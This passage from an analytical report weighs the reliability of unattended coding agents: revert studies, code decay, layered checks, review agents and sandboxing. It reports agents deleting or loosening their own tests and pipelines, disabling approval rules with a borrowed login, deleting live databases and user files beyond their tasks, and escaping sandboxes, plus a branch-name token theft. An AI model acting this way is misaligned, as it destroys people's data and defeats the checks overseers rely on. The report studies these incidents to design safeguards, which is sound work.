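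In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmark results, with company figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI (133 times shorter) and about nine minutes for Google (177 times shorter). When Naam matches the models being compared, the gap shrinks to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

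Part of the remaining gap may come from the tasks themselves, an objection Naam discusses. Researchers sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible, and if more than a fifth of the short tasks were like that, no agent could reach 80% on them. The comparison is still a good reason to distrust estimates of everyday reliability based only on benchmarks. Employees' complaints will also include some impossible requests, which an unattended agent has to recognise.

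Some reported successes also depended on human help. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six current models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

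These failure rates differ from q because they include all failures, and only failures that look like successes get released. An agent that gives up, or produces code that fails its tests, wastes money without harming anyone. An agent that fails on 20% of its tasks could still meet a q of 0.1%, but only if the checks stopped all but one in 200 of those failures.

### What happened to merged changes

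Records of what happened to code after merging come closer to measuring q. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from 2,807 public repositories with more than 100 stars each. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. Kraishan followed the merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for signs that someone had reverted them (removed their changes from the code).

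| Author of the change | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed from the human rate by more than chance could easily explain, with Codex's lower and Devin's higher. The five agents together had a revert rate of about 7.7%, which is lower than the human rate, but Codex wrote three-quarters of their changes. The other four agents together had a rate of about 13%.

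All of these rates are far above the targets for the equipment tool, where a 6.1% rate would mean 61 reverts a year. But the method probably counts many reverts that had nothing to do with the change in question. Kraishan looked at the file that each pull request changed most and counted the pull request as reverted if any later change to that file had a message typical of a revert. In a file that changes often, that message may well refer to somebody else's work. The method also misses bad changes that a developer rewrote instead of reverting. If nine in ten of the reverts counted for Codex were false alarms, and none were missed, its real rate would still be about 0.6%, or six a year in the equipment tool.

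The study is decent evidence that agents' merged code was not dramatically worse than people's, although the people's changes all came from 810 repositories where agents also worked, while many of the agents' changes came from other repositories. It does not reliably show which agent is best, because users choose which agent gets which task and may have given Codex easier ones.

Kraishan also measured later rework by counting how many further changes the same file received per 100 lines changed. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but most of this difference comes from the size of the pull requests. The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one 52, so a similar number of later changes gives Claude Code a much lower figure. Without the adjustment for size, the difference was negligible. Copilot's files received somewhat fewer later changes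 than people's, but its revert rate was about the same.

The data are also old, because people and agents opened these pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025, and suppliers have replaced the models several times since. Many of the changes also got some human attention before merging, which the equipment agent's changes will not get. A company can get a better estimate of its own rate by counting its own reverts, as Vercel does.

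### How code decays under repeated changes

Everything so far has assumed that q stays the same all year. It may change, because after a few months the equipment agent will mostly be editing code that it wrote itself. Researchers have begun to test this by having agents change the same software several times in a row.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. An agent builds a small program from scratch, then extends it at each later stage without knowing what comes next. In one problem, it writes a tool for searching Python files, then adds support for more programming languages, more complicated searches and automatic corrections. The agent never sees the tests. To pass a stage, its program must pass the new tests and all those from earlier stages.

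None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the stages. It passed 28.1% when tests from earlier stages were not counted, so about half of the stages where its new work was correct failed because of a *regression*, a fault in something the program was already supposed to do. Across all the models, the share of runs that passed the core tests, which cover what the instructions explicitly ask for, fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. Some of that fall may be because the later stages were harder. The average cost of a stage more than doubled.

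The researchers also measured two kinds of decay in the code. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* happens when an agent keeps adding special cases to a function (a named block of code) that is already complicated. To measure erosion, the researchers weighted each function by its complexity (the number of separate paths through it) times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10.

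In the equipment tool, a function that chooses an approver might start with two cases, the manager and the finance team. After a year of complaints, it might also handle deputies, part-time staff, people between departments and orders above certain prices. Each addition would be reasonable, but eventually any change to the function could break several of these cases.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source Python projects. Per stage, its erosion also grew five times as fast as theirs and its verbosity 6.6 times as fast. Telling the agents to write clean code made their initial code better, with up to a third less verbosity. It didn't slow the decay, which averaged 1.3 percentage points per stage, and the agents' programs became slightly less correct.

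Untidy code affects q only if it causes later faults. Pan and colleagues tested this more directly with 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. For the second and third change in each sequence, an agent did the same task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier work and once from its own, so any consistent difference between the results should come from the code it inherited. The test material is fairly similar to the equipment tool, since the median project had 1,744 lines of code and the median change affected 17 lines in one file.

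Agents solved a smaller share of tasks when they built on their own earlier work than when they started from the developers' code. The gap was 5.6 percentage points, and it grew to 14 points when all the tests from earlier changes also had to pass. Almost all of this gap came from faults in the agent's earlier work. In two-thirds of the cases, the agent's code was already failing an earlier test before the new task began, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. Where the agent's earlier work had passed every test and had not already solved the new task, the agent did about as well as when it started from the developers' code.

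Pan and colleagues looked at only two or three small changes to software that people had designed, so their result may not contradict the worries about erosion. The agents in *SlopCodeBench* designed everything themselves and had to add larger features. Messy structure may take more than three changes to cause problems. *SWE-CI* (2026), which tested 20 models on maintaining software over a longer period, also found that they struggled to maintain code quality, and particularly to avoid regressions.

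Pan and colleagues recommend that agents confirm that all earlier tests still pass before finishing a change. The equipment tool already requires this, but the check may help less than it seems. In the study, the tests that exposed old faults were hidden from the agents. The equipment agent can run only the tests in its repository, most of which it wrote itself, and the same misunderstanding that caused a bug can easily lead it to write a test that accepts the bug. The required check would then pass every week while the old fault stayed in place, where other changes could build on it.

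These benchmarks cover at most a few dozen steps, and the equipment agent takes 20 a week. The models in *SlopCodeBench* are also several versions old, and newer ones may well decay more slowly. Extending the measured rates to 1,000 changes would therefore be unreliable. But even modest decay would matter over a year. If q rose steadily from 0.1% in January to 0.5% in December, rather than staying at 0.1%, the company should expect three harmful changes instead of one, and its chance of a clean year would fall from 37% to about 5%. Most of the harm would come in the second half of the year, when people may be watching less closely because the spring went well.

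## Checking a change when no person reads it

A faulty change does harm only if it gets past every check. If the equipment agent got one change in five wrong, or 200 a year, its checks would have to stop 199 of them to limit harmful changes to one a year. No single check is that good, so teams run several kinds in a row, usually starting with those that need the fewest resources.

The rule about deputies shows what each kind can do. Suppose the agent's code for this rule has a fault. When a manager is on leave and the manager's deputy requests a standing desk, the tool sends the request to the deputy, who can then approve it herself.

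### What each layer finds

Type and style checks take seconds. A *type check* confirms that each piece of code receives the kind of value it needs, so it would stop the change if the agent had supplied a department instead of a person. Style checks flag problems such as unused variables and inconsistent names. Neither would stop the desk request, because the deputy is a person, which is the kind of value the code needs.

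The next check is the existing tests, which protect behaviour that somebody has already thought about, such as sending requests over €1,000 to finance. Before deputies existed, no request could reach the person who made it, so there is probably no test against that. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, also warns that tests that sometimes fail for no reason train an agent to rerun them instead of fixing the code.

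The agent also writes new tests for its change. In its test for the deputy rule, the requester, the employee on leave and the deputy are three different people, so the test passes. The agent missed the case where the requester is also the deputy, so neither its code nor its test covers it.

*Property tests* depend less on the author's imagination. Someone still has to think of a rule that must always hold, but a program then generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. The rule "nobody approves their own request" would expose the fault as soon as the program generated an employee who was also the deputy. Another useful rule is that running a job twice has the same effect as running it once, which would catch a reminder job that emails everyone again after a restart.

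*Differential tests* run the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and report every difference. Osmani recommends them mainly for large migrations, where the software's behaviour should stay the same, but they would suit the equipment tool too. A copy of the tool could replay last year's requests through both versions and list those whose approver changed. The list should be empty if the change only reworded a button, but the deputy rule would change many approvers, and the test can't show which of those changes are mistakes.

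*End-to-end tests* operate the running software as a user would, for example from filling in a form to receiving an approval email. Osmani would choose them over any other kind, because it is hard for broken software to pass them. But an agent that can read the tests can write code that handles those exact cases and little else, and if it can edit them, it can make them easier to pass.

An unattended agent therefore needs some scenarios that it can neither see nor edit. The office manager could write them as plain sentences, such as "While Anna is on leave, her deputy asks for a desk, and the request goes to somebody else." A separate agent could turn these sentences into tests. With hidden tests, the agent loses one of the benefits of end-to-end testing, which is that it can see a screenshot and the step that failed. The equipment tool could provide these details from a visible set of tests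 and report only a pass or a failure from the hidden set. When company policy changes, a correct change to the software may fail an old scenario, which someone other than the agent then has to update.

Security scanners search the code for known dangerous patterns, such as stored passwords, database queries built from users' text, and libraries with published flaws. They work best on mistakes that look the same in every program. A standard scanner can't check whether a deputy may approve her own desk, because it doesn't contain the company's rules. Anthropic combines rule-based security checks with reviews by agents, before and after software goes into use.

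The last layer is the *review agent*, an AI system that reads the change and reports faults. It can find problems that nobody wrote a test for. At Anthropic, review agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication, the step that confirms who is connecting. The engineer later said they would not have caught the problem themselves. A review agent might well check the case where the deputy is also the requester, but it might not, and a second run on the same code can give a different result.

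### Why two checks can miss the same fault

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, the second check misses 20% of the faults that got past the first, so 4% of all faults get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second misses 60% of the faults that the first missed, 12% get past both (0.2 × 0.6). With 200 faulty changes a year, the equipment tool would release 24 instead of 8.

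You can't detect this problem from the second check's overall miss rate. Out of 100 faults, the second check might miss 12 of the 20 that got past the first check and only 8 of the other 80, for an overall miss rate of 20%.

The difference grows as the company adds checks. To let through no more than one fault in 200, the equipment tool would need four independent checks that each miss 20% of faults. If the first check missed 20% but each later one missed 60% of the faults that reached it, the tool would need nine. Even nine may be too few, since the faults that survive several checks are likely to be the hardest to find.

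Checks by the same model tend to share the same mistakes. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes replaying real code changes with several models. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction in four runs, each at a different effort setting. Five copies of one model voting on a change will therefore often agree for the same wrong reason. Using a different model doesn't guarantee a correct check either, because every model failed on one change.

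Checks can also overlap because they all leave out the same circumstances. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change got past several human and automated reviews, unit tests (which exercise small pieces of code), end-to-end tests, and use by the company's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. The equipment tool could easily have a fault like this, because a test that finishes in two minutes won't show what happens to a request on its ninth day unless it simulates the passage of time.

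Companies rarely publish how well a check catches faults that earlier checks missed, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a similar figure. The company estimated that its automated reviewer could have stopped about one in three of the bugs that caused incidents on claude.ai if it had read every change. It would therefore have missed about two-thirds of these bugs, all of which had got past the safeguards of the time. That is slightly worse than the 60% miss rate in the example, even though the earlier safeguards included people and ordinary tests.

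### Making the checks less alike

The simplest remedy is to add a reviewer from a different company. In paddo's logs for five weeks of autumn 2026, OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok or Google's Gemini carried out 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. Of these, 29 found at least one serious bug. The bugs included a refund that the software counted twice after a payment timed out, and a flaw that let one user read another's files.

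These figures probably overstate the benefit. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Claude had reviewed the code at medium effort, and edits made between the two reviews introduced some of the bugs. The logs also include no second review by Claude for comparison, which would have found some of the bugs too. Still, a second supplier is cheap to add, and the replayed changes suggest that some mistakes are specific to one model.

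Reviewing a change in a separate *context* (the material a model has in front of it) also helps, because a reviewer that reads the author's explanation may accept its assumptions. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes having a second agent read each change in a fresh context before the pull request opens.

The reviewer still needs plenty of information. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run the code. Anthropic later tested its reviewer on the change that made Claude forgetful. Opus 4.7 found the bug when the related repositories were available, but Opus 4.6 did not. The equipment tool's reviewer should get the employee's original complaint, the access list and the spending rules,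 but not the agent's argument that its code is right.

A company can also require the reviewer to demonstrate each fault, for example by writing a test in which the deputy requests a desk and the request is sent to her. *My Robot Army* (Bronsdon, 2026) recommends demanding evidence for every finding. About a quarter of the second models' findings in paddo's logs were wrong, and without this requirement the coding agent might change working code in response to a false finding.

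A demonstration doesn't reveal any new faults by itself, but it makes a more suspicious reviewer affordable. OpenAI chose which findings its reviewer should report by estimating the value of each one:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Trębacz and colleagues accepted a few more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy reviewer. No person verifies the equipment tool's findings, so a false alarm there only wastes the computing time needed to run a test and perhaps delays a change. An unattended system should therefore report more of its doubtful findings than a reviewer designed for developers would.

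The loop needs a limit, however. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. According to paddo, the Claude Code team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Paddo's own reviews had no limit and kept finding bugs, some of which the previous round's fixes may have introduced. If the equipment agent can't satisfy its reviewer in three rounds, it should drop the change and tell the employee.

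### How an agent can weaken its own checks

An agent that has to make the tests pass can fix the code or change the tests. It can delete a failing test, mark it to be skipped, or replace the expected result with whatever the code now produces. It can also edit the *pipeline*, the scripts that run the tests and release the software, so that a failure no longer blocks the merge. In some common setups, a pull request runs its own version of these scripts, so the change has to pass only the weakened check.

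Banning all edits to tests would be impractical. When deputies start approving requests, for example, an old test that checks that every request goes to the manager has to change. But if a test for self-approval fails and the agent wrongly concludes that it is outdated too, the agent's edit to that test would look much the same as the legitimate one.

Neither edit has to be deliberate sabotage. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that OpenAI's model is learning to avoid its own checks. They say there is no clean way to measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer finds useful problems in code written by Codex and in code written by people.

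Agents often change pipeline files in public projects without anyone else looking at the changes. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both the application and its deployment infrastructure, which includes test pipelines, server settings and release scripts. At that rate, the equipment agent would make about 45 such changes a year.

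Soualhi and Suleiman then compared these changes with similar ones that affected only application code. For both groups, they counted the changes merged without a review or comment from any person other than the author.

| Author and dataset | Application code only | Application code and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, larger dataset (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, smaller dataset (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
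| People (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Half of the agents' uninspected infrastructure changes merged within about 31 minutes. Soualhi and Suleiman warn of a circular failure in which the build that should verify a change depends on files that the same change altered.

The study does not show that agents were weakening their tests. Most of these changes affected a test or release pipeline, but many such edits are harmless or necessary. The two datasets also differ on whether infrastructure changes get more attention or less, and the 56.2% comes from only 80 pull requests. The evidence is stronger that agents' pull requests get outside review less often than people's. Even among outside contributors with no right to change the project themselves, 82.7% of people's pull requests got an outside review, compared with 63.6% of agents'.

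Soualhi and Suleiman recommend strict access rules for particular files. The equipment tool's pipeline, hidden scenarios and approval rules could be kept in a separate repository that the agent's account can't change. This works only if the account really lacks the permission. Bashi AI's agents turned off the approval requirement using a login that had permission to do so. New code should also have to pass the tests from before the change, except any that the agent lists as outdated. A reviewer from another supplier can compare that list with the original request. The check should also count the tests that ran and block the merge if the number drops sharply, for example from 400 to nine.

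### How much review agents catch

There is no standard benchmark for AI code review. Most who publish results are vendors, and their own products often win, as Qodo, itself a vendor, points out in *AI code review benchmarks*. CodeRabbit's *What Claude Opus 4.7 means for AI code review* gives one of the few figures from which a miss rate can be calculated. With Opus 4.7, the company's review agent caught the known problem in 68 of 100 cases, up from 55 with its earlier setup. It missed the other 32, though newer models may do better.

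At Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't show how many problems the review agents miss. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as incorrect, though they may have ignored other bad findings without marking them. The agents found problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines, so they don't comment on every change.

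An average review at Anthropic took 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. At that price, reviewing all of the equipment tool's changes would cost $15,000 to $25,000 a year, possibly more than the company spends on monitors. Small changes cost less to review, and the company could save the deepest reviews for changes to approvals, access and email.

OpenAI's automated reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that its cloud agent, Codex, had written entirely by itself. Those comments led to code changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code. In a test on known bugs, it found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to reason.

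Shared blind spots would explain this result, but so would harder bugs in the code written by Codex. The test included only bugs that people had already found, so the reviewer's real miss rate is probably higher. Trębacz and colleagues conclude from the reviewer's record in daily use that it remains about as effective on code written by Codex as on code written by people.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, seem to have found much worse results. Among 3,109 pull requests by coding agents, they found that 45.20% of the 281 with comments only from automated reviewers were merged, compared with 68.37% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. They conclude that automated reviewers should assist people rather than replace them.

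The merge rates only weakly support that conclusion. People choose which pull requests to read, and they may ignore the ones they never intended to accept. About 20% of the pull requests with only automated comments were still open, twice the share for those with only human comments. The automated reviewers could comment but did not approve changes. A lower merge rate can also be a good sign if the reviewer stopped bad changes.

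Chowdhury and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noisy comments. They found that in 60.2% of the 98 automatically reviewed pull requests that closed without merging, fewer than a third of the comments contained words associated with serious problems. But they did not do the same count for the 127 that merged, whose comments may have been just as noisy.

None of these studies measures how many faults would get past all of the equipment tool's checks combined. The company could find out by planting 100 known faults in a copy of the tool and recording which checks miss each one. That would also show how much the checks overlap. Suppliers are already preparing for changes without a human author. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended its Copilot reviewer to automatically review pull requests from bots, billing the organisation because there is no licensed user to charge.

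### How the Claude Code team reviews its code

Anthropic's Claude Code team has described using these layers together. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code and runs the tests itself before a pull request opens. Each pull request then goes through the required check and two automated reviews. In the general review, several agents look for bugs in parallel and other agents vote on each finding. The second review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

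Next, a classifier sets the number of human approvers at zero, one or two, based on the change's risk. According to paddo, changes to some of Claude Code's files always need a person's approval, including those for billing, automatic updates and the test pipeline. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version before everyone else gets it. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Vercel also uses a risk classifier.

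Wang reports that merged changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging evidence that a team can let agents do most of the reading without a surge in bad changes. Users didn't necessarily see fewer faults, though, because if merges had exactly doubled and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%. Wang's figures also don't separate the effect of the review process from the effects of better models or other changes in the team's work.

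The team also tests its reviewer. It turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the score improves. A tool with a handful of incidents a year can't build up many cases this way, which is another reason to plant faults. InfoQ reports that the reviewer once spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

As paddo points out, all the reviewers in this process are Claude. The ordinary tests and human approvers provide some independence, but the equipment tool would have no human approver.

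### Whether agents make human review unnecessary

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer because agents can serve all four main purposes of review more cheaply: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. Monperrus considers it a dead end to have agents write code and people review it, because people will approve code that looks plausible and the review queue will grow as agents write more.

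Some evidence supports the part about queues. Engineered Intelligence's *The Greenfield Privilege* cites data on 10,000 developers in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%. Monperrus also notes that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their time on review, and that earlier research found human reviewers poor at catching deep logical errors.

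The argument that agents do better at review is weaker. Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs and tests check the result. Success there shows that an agent can write code that passes tests, but a reviewer has to find faults in code that already passes them. Monperrus acknowledges that a model family may have the same blind spots when reviewing code as when writing it, and suggests requiring several independent agents to agree so that fewer defects are missed. How well that works depends on how independent the agents are.

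The best reply is that a reviewer may know things that appear nowhere in the change. Examples in *code review in the age of agents* (jbohnslav) include a deadline that means certain parts of the software must not break before Tuesday, and a tool written in the programming language Rust at a company where nobody knows Rust. ezyang (2025) makes the related point that a team's members maintain a shared vision of what the system should do, while today's models have to rediscover the system each time they run.

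The equipment tool could run into this problem with the deputy rule. Suppose the office manager knows that a deputy has resigned, but the staff directory doesn't show it yet. Even if the agent's code were flawless and passed every test and review, the tool would still send purchases to someone who is about to leave.

A company can write down only some of this knowledge, such as a calendar of deadlines or a list of languages its staff can maintain, because people often don't realise that a fact matters until they hear about a change that conflicts with it. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, but the deputy rule looks too ordinary to fall into any of those groups.

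This reply is a good argument for telling people about changes, but a weaker one for making them read code. The office manager could spot the problem from one sentence, "From tomorrow, deputies can approve purchases while a manager is away." Reading 20 such sentences a week would take a few minutes. If a change affected who can spend money, the office manager would have to receive the sentence before the release.

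## Limiting what an agent in the cloud can reach

Tests and review agents examine a change after the coding agent has written it. By then the coding agent has run commands, read files and connected to other systems, and mistakes in those actions may never appear in a pull request. The *blast radius* is the most damage that one mistaken or hijacked agent could do with the access it has. A company can reduce it by limiting that access, even if the agent doesn't become more reliable.

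### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Reports differ on which credential the agent used, so the best starting point is the account by the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, a storage disk at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It looked for a key that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that key to add and remove web domains. Crane didn't know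 that it also worked for everything else in Railway's programming interface, including deleting volumes.

The deletion took a single command and nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. The volume's backups were stored in the same volume, so they were deleted too, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

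Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reprints Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the company also keeps off-site copies for disasters and that the agent's command had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

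Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertises protection against destructive commands, and the agent had been given written rules against them. The rule the agent quoted afterwards covers commands to Git, the program that tracks code changes, so a literal reader might not apply it to a storage disk. Crane argues more broadly that such rules only advise a model, and that the systems the agent connects to have to enforce them. That seems right whether or not the quoted rule covered storage disks.

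Crane writes that Railway's keys have no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers keys for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project key can cover a single environment. PocketOS's key covered the whole account, although Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating keys didn't make the choice obvious. These options limit where a key works, but Abdelwahab mentions no way to restrict one to managing domains. Even a narrower key for PocketOS's live domains would have needed access to the live environment, so it might still have been able to delete the volume there.

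Online commenters mostly blamed the founder, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. PocketOS did leave a powerful key where an agent could read it. Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions in its dashboard already were. The loss happened only because the agent, the customer and the provider all made mistakes, and a company setting up an agent can control only some of these.

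### The parts of a cloud setup

If the equipment agent works in the cloud, the service starts a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own files, when the agent picks up the complaint about the monitor, and deletes it when the task ends. The machine contains a copy of the tool's code and little else, so there is no forgotten key for the agent to find. Anything a malicious ticket tricks the agent into installing is deleted with the machine, so the next task starts clean. The main drawback is the work of keeping the machine's template up to date, because an outdated library in it can make every task fail. Anthropic moved its developers' coding to remote virtual machines and found the change relatively painless.

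Inside the machine, a *sandbox* limits which files, networks and commands the agent can use. It also stops the agent from altering the program that runs it and records its actions, which may be on the same machine. Similarly, when Codex runs on a developer's own computer, the operating system typically confines it to the current project's folder, and network access is off by default, according to OpenAI's documentation. Sandboxes need some upkeep because ordinary development tools often write files in unexpected places and fail until someone adds an exception.

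The agent usually needs some network access, for example to download a library. A list of allowed destinations limits it to those addresses. This mainly protects against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can't send the company's data to an address the attacker chose. The agent could still leak data through an allowed site, perhaps by posting it in a public comment. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes allowing expected destinations, blocking some others and asking a person about unfamiliar ones. An unattended agent has nobody to ask, so all unfamiliar destinations should be blocked. Someone has to update the list whenever a supplier moves its downloads to a new address.

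The agent also needs its own *identity*, meaning an account that no person uses. The company can then tell the agent's actions from an employee's, give it fewer permissions, and switch it off without locking anyone out. Bashi AI's agents could change the merge rules because they used the technical lead's login. Anthropic recommends giving every agent a single-purpose identity with the fewest permissions its job requires. An extra account takes little work, but someone has to review its permissions now and then, because people tend to add them for one task and forget to remove them.

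A *scoped credential* is a key or token that permits only named actions on named resources, often for a short time. For the monitor complaint, the agent might receive a key that can add code to one branch of one repository for an hour. The time limit restricts how long a thief could use a stolen key. It does very little to prevent the agent's own mistakes, which can do damage well before the key expires. At PocketOS, the damage took nine seconds. Limits on actions and resources do more to contain mistakes, but they take the most work to set up, because someone has to find out what each kind of task needs and some cloud services don't offer fine enough limits.

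The last part is a *broker*, a separate service that holds the keys and uses them on the agent's behalf. To email the employee about her monitor, the agent would send the broker a ticket number and some text. The broker would check that it permits this kind of request, look up the address and send the message with its own mail key. The agent never has the key, so it can't leak the key or use it for something else.

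SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that researchers found a way to steal access tokens from Codex's working environments by putting malicious text in branch names. OpenAI fixed the flaw and also limited what the tokens could do and how long they lasted. A broker would have kept these tokens out of the environment.

Railway's remote server for AI tools works partly like a broker. The customer signs in through a browser and chooses which projects an agent may use. No key stays on the customer's disk, and the agent gets predefined operations. If one of these operations deletes a volume, an agent can still choose the wrong volume, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

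The company also has to maintain the broker and add an operation whenever the agent needs to do something new. Because the broker holds all the keys, a fault in it could be worse than a fault in any one agent. For the equipment tool, which has 60 users, a broker with five or six operations is probably manageable, but one that covered every system in the company would soon be a larger project than the tool itself.

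### Files deleted by GPT-5.6

In July 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 began reporting that it had deleted their files. One of them, AI startup founder Matt Shumer, lost most of the personal folder on a Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the main agent had started a second agent to review its work, and during a clean-up the second agent ran a command to delete the whole folder.

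Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI, explained the cause in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. A setting called HOME stores the location of the user's personal folder. GPT-5.6 sometimes tried to point this setting to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real personal folder by mistake. Presumably the change had not taken effect when the clean-up command ran. Sottiaux found that this happened most often when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without its sandbox or action reviewer.

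OpenAI's *Codex Manual* lists the setting as "danger-full-access", so users had some warning. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that Sottiaux accepted that the model shouldn't behave this way even with full access. OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare and promised further safeguards, including steering more users towards safer modes.

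The explanation doesn't cover every report. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes how the developer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 for a small set of test data. The model produced it, ran its tests, then began a clean-up he hadn't requested and deleted the live database. Lemos had made a backup an hour earlier.

OpenAI had also seen related behaviour before the release. In one case from its *system card*, the document it publishes about a model's risks, a user asked GPT-5.6 to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them where the user had said they were. According to 鹭羽, it then chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, shut down the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It stopped when the user objected, and admitted that some unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone.

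A sandbox on the user's computer would have protected the personal folders, but not necessarily the three machines, which were elsewhere and controlled through a service the agent had a legitimate reason to connect to. A credential valid only for machines 1, 2 and 3 would have stopped the deletion. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that, according to the system card, instructions to be especially persistent make this behaviour worse. A company is likely to give an unattended agent that kind of instruction, since nobody will be there to help when it gets stuck.

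*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, was less prone to escaping its sandbox in Anthropic's controlled tests. Other new models still draw complaints. *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, an unverified bug report by lasertiger, blames OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 in costs.

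### Permissions for the equipment tool

The company can record its decisions about the equipment agent in one table. In this table, a *fixed interface* means a few predefined operations that the broker carries out. The broker rejects any other request.

| Resource | What the agent may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Read and write | Changing the code is the agent's job. It can't change the release scripts, hidden scenarios or approval rules, which are stored separately. |
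| Test database | Read and write | The employees and requests in it are invented, so the agent can ruin it and rebuild it in minutes. |
| Live database | Fixed interface only | The agent needs figures such as the number of requests waiting more than three days. It doesn't need to read why someone wants a special chair. |
| Staff directory | Never | An invented directory with the same fields is enough for building and testing. |
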